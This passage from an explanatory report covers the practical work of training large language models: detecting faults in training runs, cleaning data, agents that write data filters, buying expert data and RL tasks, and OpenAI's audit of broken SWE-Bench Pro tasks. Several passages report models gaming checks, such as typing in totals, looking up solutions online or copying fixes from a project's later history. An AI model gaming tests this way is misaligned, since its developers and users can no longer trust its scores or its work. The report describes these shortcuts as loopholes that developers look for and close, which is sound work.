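These comparisons work only if the reference version is correct. If it contains the same bug, Plumbline will miss it. The gradient check also uses only the model's first layers and a single step, so it can miss faults that build up. To catch those, Plumbline runs the full model for 100 steps and checks that training is stable and follows the recipe. It does not yet compare the result with an earlier run, so a model that trains smoothly but learns too little, as SmolLM3 did, could pass this test.

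*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tries to rule out bugs introduced by splitting a model across many chips. The system takes the model's logical specification as correct and checks that the split version is equivalent to it. BLOOM's and SmolLM3's bugs both came from splitting the model, so this kind of check directly addresses their source. It does not detect a bad batch of data or a GPU that starts to fail in its eleventh month.

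### Why a person still looks at the curve

The documented cases differ most in how long the fault lasted before anyone recognized it.

| Run | First sign | Time to detection | Cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Loss explosions | Soon after each one | Unstable training | Go back, lower the learning rate | 17 explosions, at least three changes of method |
| PaLM | Loss spikes | Soon after each one | Certain batches in certain states of the model | Go back, skip data | About 20 restarts |
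| BLOOM | None in the loss | 10 days | Gradient limit applied on one GPU only | Merge the mismatched copies | 4 to 12 days of repair |
| SmolLM3 | Weak results for its size | 1 trillion tokens | Same random seed on every GPU | Correct the seed, start again | About 9% more pretraining |
| GPT-4.5 | Several seemingly unrelated faults | Unpublished | Summation bug in PyTorch | Correct one line | Unpublished |
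| ByteDance's faulty GPU | Loss spike in the first run | Several reruns | Defective arithmetic circuits | Remove the nodes | Up to ten partial runs |

The signals are ambiguous even to experts. An OpenAI engineer guessed that about half the things that looked really bad during the GPT-4.5 run turned out to be fine, according to the web notes *GPT-4.5*, and added that a lower share would mean they weren't looking closely enough. Software that stopped the run at every such alarm would waste a lot of cluster time, but waiting for certainty would let real faults continue.

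A monitoring program could learn from past decisions, but engineers often find out whether a decision was right much later or not at all. If they skip some data after a loss spike and the loss recovers, they may never learn whether it would have recovered anyway. BloombergGPT's loss stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed. Finding failures late also wastes GPU time. In a sample of program failures on a Microsoft platform that Wen and colleagues cite, 24% happened during evaluation, but these used 81% of the sample's GPU time.

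Repeating the run on a smaller cluster does not always show whether a GPU is defective. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same job on 64 and on 128 healthy GPUs, the loss differed by more than the change a defective GPU caused. More detailed measurement can also slow the run or hide the fault. Recording every operation made training take almost eight times as long, and heavy monitoring lowered the error rate on two faulty GPUs by changing the timing of their work. To be certain of the cause, engineers may have to repeat the original run on the original machines, which cannot do other work in the meantime.

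Deterministic training makes some of these questions much easier to answer. After changing the code for speed, ByteDance's engineers sometimes deliberately go back several steps, rerun them, and check that the new loss curve matches the old one exactly. A script can do this comparison, so it doesn't require someone experienced at reading loss curves. The method doesn't work for changes meant to alter what the model learns, such as a new optimizer or data mixture, because the curves should then differ.

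### Recipes that prevent the problem

Better recipes have also made loss spikes much less of an obstacle than OPT and PaLM suggest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with much of the calculation in an 8-bit format. The run recovered from any loss spikes without the engineers having to go back to an earlier checkpoint. They scaled small blocks of numbers separately, so one very large value could not spoil the precision of all the others, and they kept sensitive parts of the model in higher-precision formats.

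Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, went further in *Kimi K2* (2025), which reports 15.5 trillion tokens of training without a single loss spike. The developers wanted to use Muon, an optimizer that learns more from each token than the usual one. In tests, however, Muon made some of the scores that compare queries with keys grow far too large. The developers added a rule that acts when the largest score S exceeds a limit τ. It multiplies the weights behind the queries and those behind the keys by

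√(τ/S)

Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the two reductions together bring the largest score back to τ. The rule runs automatically after each step, so nobody has to watch for this kind of spike or decide how to respond.

These two runs show that engineers can design out a fault that once took repeated manual work. The evidence covers only two successful models, and developers have less reason to publish a failed run. A smooth loss curve also does not rule out errors like BLOOM's or SmolLM3's. Kimi K2 needed its rule because a more efficient optimizer had introduced a new instability. Its developers found that instability in a smaller test run before committing the full cluster.

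## How much of data cleaning runs without people?

Even a run without faults will produce a poor model if the training text is bad, and nobody can check that text by reading it all. Twenty trillion tokens, somewhat fewer than Beam was pretrained on, come to about 15 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take one person about 500,000 working years. Software therefore does almost all of the cleaning, and people decide what it should look for.

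Dolma 3, the corpus for the Olmo 3 models, is a well-documented example. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the models with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for most of the cleaning steps.

### From raw pages to a clean pool

Olmo 3's developers started with web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had already collected. They used 104 of its snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. Even one in a million of these would be more than 250,000 documents, which would take one person about four working years to read at two minutes each.

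A program extracted the text from the page code. Simple rules then removed 84.6% of documents, including pages that came from spam or adult sites, were too short or too long, or were full of symbols or repeated phrases. A classifier removed everything that wasn't in English. People chose the language, the blocklist and the thresholds, though they took most of the rules from DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project from 2024.

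Software next removed duplicates in three passes. The first computed a short fingerprint of every document and dropped exact copies, which made up 67% of what was left. The second looked for near-copies, such as the same article under a different header. Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take about 80 billion billion comparisons, so the software used a shortcut called MinHash. It cuts each document into short overlapping strings, turns the strings into numbers with a random function and keeps the smallest number. If A and B are the sets of strings in two documents, the chance that their smallest numbers match is

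|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the share of all their strings that they have in common. Repeating this with many random functions brings similar documents together, and the software compares only those directly. This pass removed another 23%. The third deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as menus and footers, and left 9.7 billion documents. The developers had to decide how similar two documents could be and which copy to keep (they kept the newest).

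The developers trained a small classifier to tell good text from ordinary web text. Their good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier scored each page, and software sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each. In one topic, for example, the final corpus might leave out the worst 40% of the text and repeat the best 5% seven times.

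A model can also supply the examples, so people only have to describe what they want. For FineWeb-Edu, another open corpus from 2024, Llama 3 rated pages for educational value and a classifier learned from its ratings, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026).

Private information needed more human judgement. Dolma 3 also includes text from academic PDFs, and the crawler had picked up 238 million files of all kinds. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Human annotators helped identify which types of document were unsuitable. A language model then checked the first page of each file for personal details, another identified the type of document, and fixed rules determined which files to keep. This process removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

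Many developers don't have to repeat all this work, because they can download a corpus that has already been cleaned. SK Telecom's A.X K2 was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists Nvidia's open corpora as the main sources of its English web text and code. Reuse also passes on the original developers' choices. For example, DCLM's developers had already used two of the datasets that Olmo 3's developers used as examples of good text.

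### Removing test questions

Benchmark questions often end up on the web with their answers, and a model that has trained on them may score better than it should. Olmo 3's developers wrote a tool that searches each document for short runs of words that match the benchmarks. When it finds a match, it checks the surrounding words and removes the document if enough of them also match. They used it on the data for mid-training, the stage after pretraining, because models seem to memorize most strongly near the end of training.

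The first version of the tool for removing benchmark questions from the data failed on SQuAD, a reading test, because of a preprocessing bug, and it mishandled DROP, another reading test. The developers fixed both problems and adjusted the threshold after reading many examples. A script could catch bugs like these by planting benchmark questions in the data and checking that the tool removes them.

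Some popular datasets contained entire test sets. Removing the leaked questions substantially lowered the scores on some benchmarks, including DROP. It raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, apparently because the leaked copies had a different format from the real test.

### Text that models write

Models now write a good deal of training text. Olmo 3's developers label about 58% of the 100 billion tokens in its mid-training mix as synthetic. For one of the math datasets, they had a model write 100 new problems, with solutions, for each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. Adding this data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points.

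People still decide what the model should write, and their guesses are often wrong. The developers tried five kinds of synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron corpus, and four were worse than ordinary web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a more systematic search that involved training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination of prompt, writing model and source text. The best combination produced a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

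Generating text at this scale takes a lot of computing. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translated 155 million documents into 36 languages, and the part that used large language models took about 3.1 million GPU-hours. That is roughly three times as many as the main pretraining stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, though the translation ran on older, slower chips.

### Testing data by training on it

Text that looks clean can still train a poor model. The best way to test a filter is to train the same small model on each version of the data, with everything else unchanged, and compare the results. DCLM turned this into a competition with a fixed model and training recipe, where entrants could change only the data. FineWeb also compared filters and ways of removing duplicates by how well the resulting models performed.

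The method behind Dolma 3's mix of sources is an example of such an experiment. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) started with web text in 24 topics and changed the collection five times, as developers do while a corpus is growing. They added code in 15 programming languages, then six sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. They then reformatted the PDFs, dropped one source and split the PDFs by topic. This left 64 groups of text, and each change could alter the best proportions for all of them.

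To find good proportions, the researchers trained many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, using a different random mix every time. For each test task i, they fitted a curve to the results:

fᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

Here p is the list of proportions and fᵢ is the predicted error on the task. The numbers cᵢ and Aᵢ come from the trial runs. A solver then looked for the mix with the lowest average error, without repeating any text too often. If group j has Nⱼ tokens, the whole run uses R tokens and no text may appear more than k times, its share can be at most

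pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R

With k = 4 and a trillion training tokens, a group with 50 billion tokens could make up at most 20% of the mix.

Repeating all this after every change took 832 trial runs. To save computing, the researchers froze the proportions among the groups that hadn't changed. If three old sources had shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new source should get 60% of the total, the old ones shrink to 10%, 10% and 20%. Because the shares must add up to 100%, the solver then has to find only one number instead of three. In a variant, they froze most of these proportions but recalculated some. When they added code, for example, they also recalculated the share of web pages about software, because both affect the same skills.

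They tested the final mixes by training billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how much lower the average error was on 52 tasks, compared with a model trained on each source in proportion to its size.

| Method | Trial runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate everything, many trials | 832 | 12.2% |
| Recalculate everything, few trials | 216–272 | 10.8% |
| Reuse the results of old trials | 268 | 11.4% |
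| Freeze all unchanged proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Freeze most of them | 272 | 12.0% |

The best mix reached the comparison model's final result in about a third of the training steps. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, all 832 trial runs together took less compute than training one of the billion-parameter models, and about 0.04% of the compute needed to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model.

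A script can run this whole search, but it optimizes only for the tasks that people include. Ettinger and colleagues tried a mid-training mix with much more mathematics and code. The resulting model scored higher in math than the one trained on the mix they chose (60.8 versus 57.3), but lower at answering questions in words (65.9 versus 73.1). Which model is better depends on what the developers want it for, so no experiment can settle the question.

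The developers of the Laguna coding models used a similar system, and in each study they used about 60 trial models with half a billion parameters each. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, the search started from a mix that people had designed by hand.

### Where small experiments mislead

The data that works best for a small model isn't always best for a large one. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 corpora and found that results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora was better for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. A team making ten independent choices with that accuracy would get all of them right about 11% of the time. The damage is probably smaller than this suggests, since most mistakes are likely to involve corpora of similar quality.

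Very small trial models are less reliable. Chen and colleagues measured how well trial models ranked data mixes for a billion-parameter model. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for trial models with 15 million parameters or more but only 0.73 for those with one million. Even the 30-million-parameter models were noisy enough that the mix with the lowest predicted error did worse in practice than one closer to the natural proportions.

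Other researchers have found ways to make small tests more dependable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that rankings are stable across several training settings if the small models use low learning rates. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that data choices affected models with 57 million and 760 million parameters in similar ways, though the degree of similarity depended on the test text. The method in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) avoids tiny models by training larger ones on separate datasets and averaging their weights to imitate different mixes.

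Repeating data is a known source of wrong rankings. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better when it saw a set of Wikipedia-based text 36 times rather than 24, but a model with 80 million parameters did better with 24. This is a large change for such a small difference in model size, and it supports Reflection's decision to shrink the data along with the test models when it developed Beam.

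Benchmarks can also reward filters that are too narrow. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers like the ones in DCLM and Dolma 3. Such a classifier in effect ranks a document x by the ratio

p_good(x) / p_web(x)

where p_good and p_web are the chances of finding that document among the good examples and in ordinary web text. A document can therefore rank highly because it is unusual for the web, even if it isn't typical of the good examples. As the researchers made the filter stricter, their models generally did better on a school science test. But with some sets of good examples, strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves than models trained on unfiltered text. The best science scores came from using the science test's own questions as the good examples.

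This matters for DCLM because, as *OLMoE* (2024) points out, its developers chose the data through repeated tests on benchmarks including MMLU, a broad exam. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that DCLM's filter probably selects too little code. Developers can fix that by adding code from other sources, as Olmo 3's developers did, but only if they know about the gap.

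Gaps in less common kinds of text are harder to notice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automated filters can wrongly remove text in dialects such as African American English. For *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers read the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples from each classifier before training test models. This check is sensible, but it requires someone who can read the language, and 50 samples will miss most rare errors.

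Errors in format can go unnoticed for the same reason. When Olmo 3's developers left special chat markers in some mid-training data, the model began to put them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46. The developers caught the problem because it lowered a benchmark score, but most formats and languages have no benchmark that would reveal such an error.

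### Agents that design the filters

The mixing software described above can only adjust the proportions of groups that people have defined. Since early 2026, several teams have let AI models write the cleaning or selection rules.

In *Data Darwinism Part II*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) used four models in a loop. One looked for problems in sample documents, another wrote cleaning instructions, a third followed them, and the last scored the results from 1 to 10. The loop ran 30 times for each of eight kinds of academic text, and the best instructions reduced 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. They mostly removed web clutter and tidied the formatting, with rules to protect content such as equations, drug names and code.

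The researchers then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each. The average score on 18 benchmarks was 44.13 with the cleaned text, 40.17 with the same text before cleaning and 42.42 with DCLM. Nearly 90% of the gain from cleaning came from four multiple-choice tests, on which the model trained on uncleaned text did little better than guessing. Without those tests, DCLM would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the cleaned text. Mi and colleagues call the comparison with DCLM not entirely fair because the cleaned corpus was purely academic. Cleaning made the model slightly worse on some tests of everyday situations, possibly because it removed informal language.

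In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote programs to select about 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus that Nvidia had already cleaned. After each attempt, a model with 125 million parameters trained on a sample of the selection, and the agent used the model's score to revise the program. The agents wrote 1,200 programs, which took about 800 GPU-hours to test. One of the two winning programs picked a third of its documents at random. To choose the rest, it repeatedly drew three documents and kept one, favoring varied wording, predictable text and typical length.

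The winning programs beat three human-designed methods, including DCLM's classifier, at predicting unseen text from the corpus. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest model size tested, the error was 0.7064 for the better of the two programs, 0.7124 for the best human-designed method and 0.7499 for DCLM's classifier. Picking documents at random gave a slightly lower error than any of these, 0.7055. The test text came from the same corpus, which favours a random sample, and DCLM's classifier was designed for much dirtier text. On 22 benchmark tasks, the best program scored 0.273 and random selection 0.261, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents can clearly write working filters, but these results are weak evidence that their filters improve on the cleaning Nvidia had already done.

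The agents were also reliable with a different kind of data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had them choose 10,000 of 665,000 image-and-text examples for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. Fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashed because of the agents. After ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.7's selection had an average score of 33.7, compared with 33.3 and 33.2 for two published methods and 31.9 for random selection. Training on all the examples gave 37.1.

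Most of the agents' attempts were small changes to one idea. In one session, only two of the ten attempts used a new kind of strategy, and most of the others just changed how many examples came from each source. Giving the agents research papers to consult didn't help much. But when the researchers required the agents to adapt a published method in every attempt, an agent combined two ways of selecting examples and beat the published methods with a tenth as much data. Newer models may need less of this guidance.

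The time it takes to test a filter may be harder to reduce. Mi and colleagues had a model score samples because testing each set of instructions by training a new model would have taken thousands of GPU-hours. They also found that differences between datasets often appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and that the rankings could be reversed earlier in training. An agent can write a new filter in minutes but may still need a long training run to find out whether the filter works.

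## Why do developers still buy data and training tasks from people?

Filtered web text can teach a model how people write, but it rarely shows how an accountant closes a company's books or how to tell whether a model has done so correctly. Developers need this material for the later training stages and buy much of it from companies that hire experts. A model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can run the code and check whether it works, but few other jobs give such clear feedback. According to the Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026), no objective test can show whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria.

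### What developers buy, and from whom

Developers buy expert-written answers for models to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. They also buy graded comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two answers or scores each against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Licensed archives provide material that isn't on the open web, such as the licensed code Reflection used for some of Beam's tests. Suppliers sell whole RL environments too.

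In early 2026, Barber and Denain surveyed 18 people at start-ups and AI developers about the market for RL environments. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for RL were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. A founder said that developers behind the leaders tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Fine-tuning by imitation needs only one good worked example of a task, while RL needs a reliable way to check results and many attempts with different outcomes.

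Mercor is the best-documented supplier. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to recruit engineers for technology companies, and it switched to supplying experts after AI developers kept asking for them. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection, according to The Information. Surge AI, a rival, passed $1 billion in annual revenue without outside investment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Surge's founder estimated in 2025 that the company worked with more than a million contractors, according to a profile by AI Engineer. Scale AI, Turing and Handshake AI sell similar services, and Barber and Denain found a growing number of start-ups that specialize in RL environments.

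Developers also build environments themselves, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their plans private. For AI research tasks, their own staff are the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that in-house work had recently grown substantially.

### How experts are hired and paid

Low-skilled crowd workers produced much of the data behind the first chatbots. Mercor says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that developers began to look for engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers instead around 2024. In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

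The work can be unsteady even when the hourly rate is high. The Chinese feature follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI and answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. An AI interviewer asked about her résumé, and Mercor then required her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the result. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

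Katya's case may not be typical, but Mercor's figures suggest that most of its experts work only occasionally. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), says the network has more than five million experts. The company has also said that about 30,000 work on its platform in a week. If both figures are right, fewer than one in 150 works in any given week. This suits developers, who can staff a project with hundreds of specialists in days and drop them just as quickly.

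### What developers spend

Nobody has good statistics on total spending. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies. Mercor's accounts are firmer evidence. The Information saw documents showing that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models. According to a Chinese summary of the same documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), Mercor pays contractors around two-thirds of its revenue. The research firm Sacra estimated that Mercor's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October.

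| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One RL task | $200 to $2,000; in rare cases $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Faithful copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive use of an environment | Four to five times the shared price | Barber and Denain |

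These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about 16 times Mercor's revenue from all its customers in the first half. ddkang's older *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that human data for the later stages of training costs more than the marginal compute. Both can be true because Anthropic's total presumably includes experiments and serving users as well as final training runs. For a single RL task, human data and compute cost similar amounts. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training.

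In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, arguing that most useful data sits in companies, universities and private archives. So far, Barber and Denain's interviewees have had more trouble with quality than with money. One founder said finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work was.

### The life of an RL environment

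A developer could improve its model's spreadsheet skills by training it on tasks such as Barber and Denain's example of building a pivot table (a summary that groups and totals rows of data) to show revenue by region.

Someone has to think of the task and write the instructions. One founder says that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for this work than training in machine learning. A heavy user of coding agents may know better than an AI researcher what models still get wrong. Models can also draft tasks, and one wrote new math problems for Olmo 3. Contractors sometimes use a model to do their work without permission, so a developer may pay expert rates for text it could have generated itself.

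Engineers then build a copy of the spreadsheet program, in which the model can make mistakes without affecting real data. AI models write much of the code for such copies, but a researcher at one developer complained that the results were often too buggy to be useful. A copy can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy supports 300, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds such software (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*).

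The task also needs a check to score the model's work. For the pivot table, a script can compare the model's totals with a reference solution. For a slide presentation, another model may have to grade the result against an expert's rubric. Even in programming, a check may miss part of what people want, because clumsy code can pass the same tests as well-designed code.

The supplier also has to test the check for shortcuts, and the first version usually has some. If the script only compares the visible totals, the model can type in the numbers instead of building a working table. In coding tasks, models have looked up solutions online or found them in later versions of the same project. A good way to find such loopholes is to have a model attempt the task many times. A person or a second model then has to read the attempts and decide in which ones the model cheated.

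The task must also be hard, but not too hard. In GRPO, a common RL method, the model attempts the same task several times, and software compares each score r with the group's average r̄:

A = r − r̄

(Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts score 1 for succeeding and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so A is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

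Several interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a true pass rate of 2%, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 73% for 64 attempts and 92% for 128. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so a supplier can ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer.

Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the developer may drop that task and move on to harder ones. A script can measure the pass rate and retire the task. Pass rates can rise quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the pass rate of the leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If training tasks become too easy at a similar rate, a developer has to replace most of its tasks within a year, which helps explain why developers keep buying them.

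### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, provides the best public evidence of how often such tasks are faulty. Its tasks come from the history of real software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests for the new feature without breaking anything else. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the benchmark as a replacement for an older one in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

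An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents investigated each task several times in its original code, where they could run the tests and see whether nearby files explained an unclear instruction. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

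In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the software's analysis, and they sent disagreements for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, and some instructions left out requirements that a model could not reasonably infer. Other instructions pointed toward the wrong behavior. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little to catch incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

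The true share of broken tasks could be higher than either figure, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The best score, 80.3%, is also suspicious, because if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests and copying could each explain some of those points. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

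Many RL environments for coding consist of an old version of a project, a description of the change and a set of tests. A faulty task gives a wrong score in a benchmark, but in training it changes the model. Tests that are too strict penalize correct work, and tests that check too little reward unfinished work. Developers can remove many of the impossible tasks by checking the pass rate, because the model never solves them. Tasks with weak tests are harder to catch, since the model passes them often enough for them to look useful.

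Mechanize estimates that each task uses $2,400 of compute, so 300 broken tasks in a set of 1,000 would use up $720,000, more than the 300 tasks would cost at the usual prices. The share of broken tasks may well be lower in sets that developers buy, because SWE-Bench Pro's tasks came from an automatic process rather than from experts writing them individually. OpenAI used agents to find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro, but it now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

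### Lawsuits, breaches and competitors

Data can pose legal risks as well as quality problems. The legal risk can depend more on how a developer obtains a text than on how it uses it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books, which the judge allowed.

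Software companies can also help or hinder AI developers. Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and such partners know their own products better than anyone who copies them. Amazon, by contrast, has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

Suppliers hold sensitive information about their customers, because tasks and rubrics show what a developer is trying to teach its models. In March 2026 hackers got into Mercor through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that many AI tools use. They took about four terabytes of data, which according to Lazarus included contractors' passport scans and interview recordings, and records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its RL pipelines. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended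 its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

Accounts differ on how much business Mercor lost because of the breach. Foody told Lazarus in July that every frontier lab had expanded its work with the company since the breach. A day later, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of it, and later that month 茄子 wrote that Meta had still not returned. Foody may not count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor's revenue still kept growing, and Lazarus suggests that the developers may have had no other supplier for work on this scale.

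A competitor can also buy part of a supplier. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Scale's other customers now had to send their training plans to a company nearly half owned by a rival. The newsletter Forward Future described an exodus from Scale soon afterwards. At the time, Surge was seeking its first outside investment at a valuation of $15 billion or more.

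These risks give developers a reason to make their own tasks even when bought ones are better. If they use a model to write tasks in-house, they expose fewer of their plans to outsiders, but they still need a licence for the material the model works from.

### Could models write and check their own tasks?

Models already contribute to every stage of an environment's life cycle, and the audit suggests that they are useful for finding broken tasks. With one researcher making the final decisions, the agents found 200 broken tasks, compared with 249 found by panels of five engineers. OpenAI notes that such faults had been costly or impractical to find at scale until recently, and stronger models should find more of them.

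Developers may not need separate tasks for every skill either. Surge trained a model in CoreCraft, a simulated customer-support organization it had built. The model improved on tasks it had not seen and on outside benchmarks, according to AI Engineer's profile. If skills generally carry over this well, a fairly small number of good environments could cover a lot of work. However, one founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks carry over less well to other abilities.

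Foody expects the opposite trend, with demand for specialized knowledge growing as models improve. A model has to learn both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* indexes 29 benchmarks, which together cover 924 of the 18,797 job tasks listed in O\*NET, or about 5%. This is weak evidence that each of the other 17,873 tasks needs its own experts, because Mercor makes money by filling gaps in benchmark coverage and a model may be good at a task that nobody has tested.

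Mercor's sales show that developers still think experts are worth paying for, but not how long they will think so. The company expects foundation-model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, mainly because it hopes to sell more to other businesses. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Most of the experts are contractors, not employees, so this comparison doesn't show that models have replaced them. Mercor pays them far more than its margins would leave for employee salaries.

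A model that writes both a task and its check can make the same mistake in both. If two checkers each miss one fault in five and their errors are independent, both will miss only one fault in 25. But a second copy of the same model would probably miss many of the same faults as the first. People tend to make different mistakes from the model, so they are useful as checkers even if they are no more accurate. A model from another developer might do the same job more cheaply.

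Choosing the standard for a task is harder to automate than checking work against it. A model can check that the regional totals in a spreadsheet add up, but it cannot determine from the numbers alone whether a company wants to subtract refunds from the region that made the sale or from head office. Someone at the company has to make that choice, but only once, and a model can then apply it to thousands of tasks. Human work per task should therefore fall a great deal, even if new kinds of work keep requiring new decisions about what counts as success.

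A fair test would train one copy of a model on tasks from experts and another on tasks from models, at equal cost, then compare the two on work that neither set of tasks covered. Large developers can run this test privately, and their spending in 2026 suggests that they still found the experts' tasks worth buying.

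## How much of the work can current models do alone?

OpenAI has begun to measure how much of its own research work its models can do. In October 2026, its agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers.

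RL requires inference code, which is also used after training. Most of the chips in Beam's main RL stage ran inference to generate attempts. A company whose agents can watch a run but can't write inference code will still need engineers for the later stages of training.

### How OpenAI made its estimates

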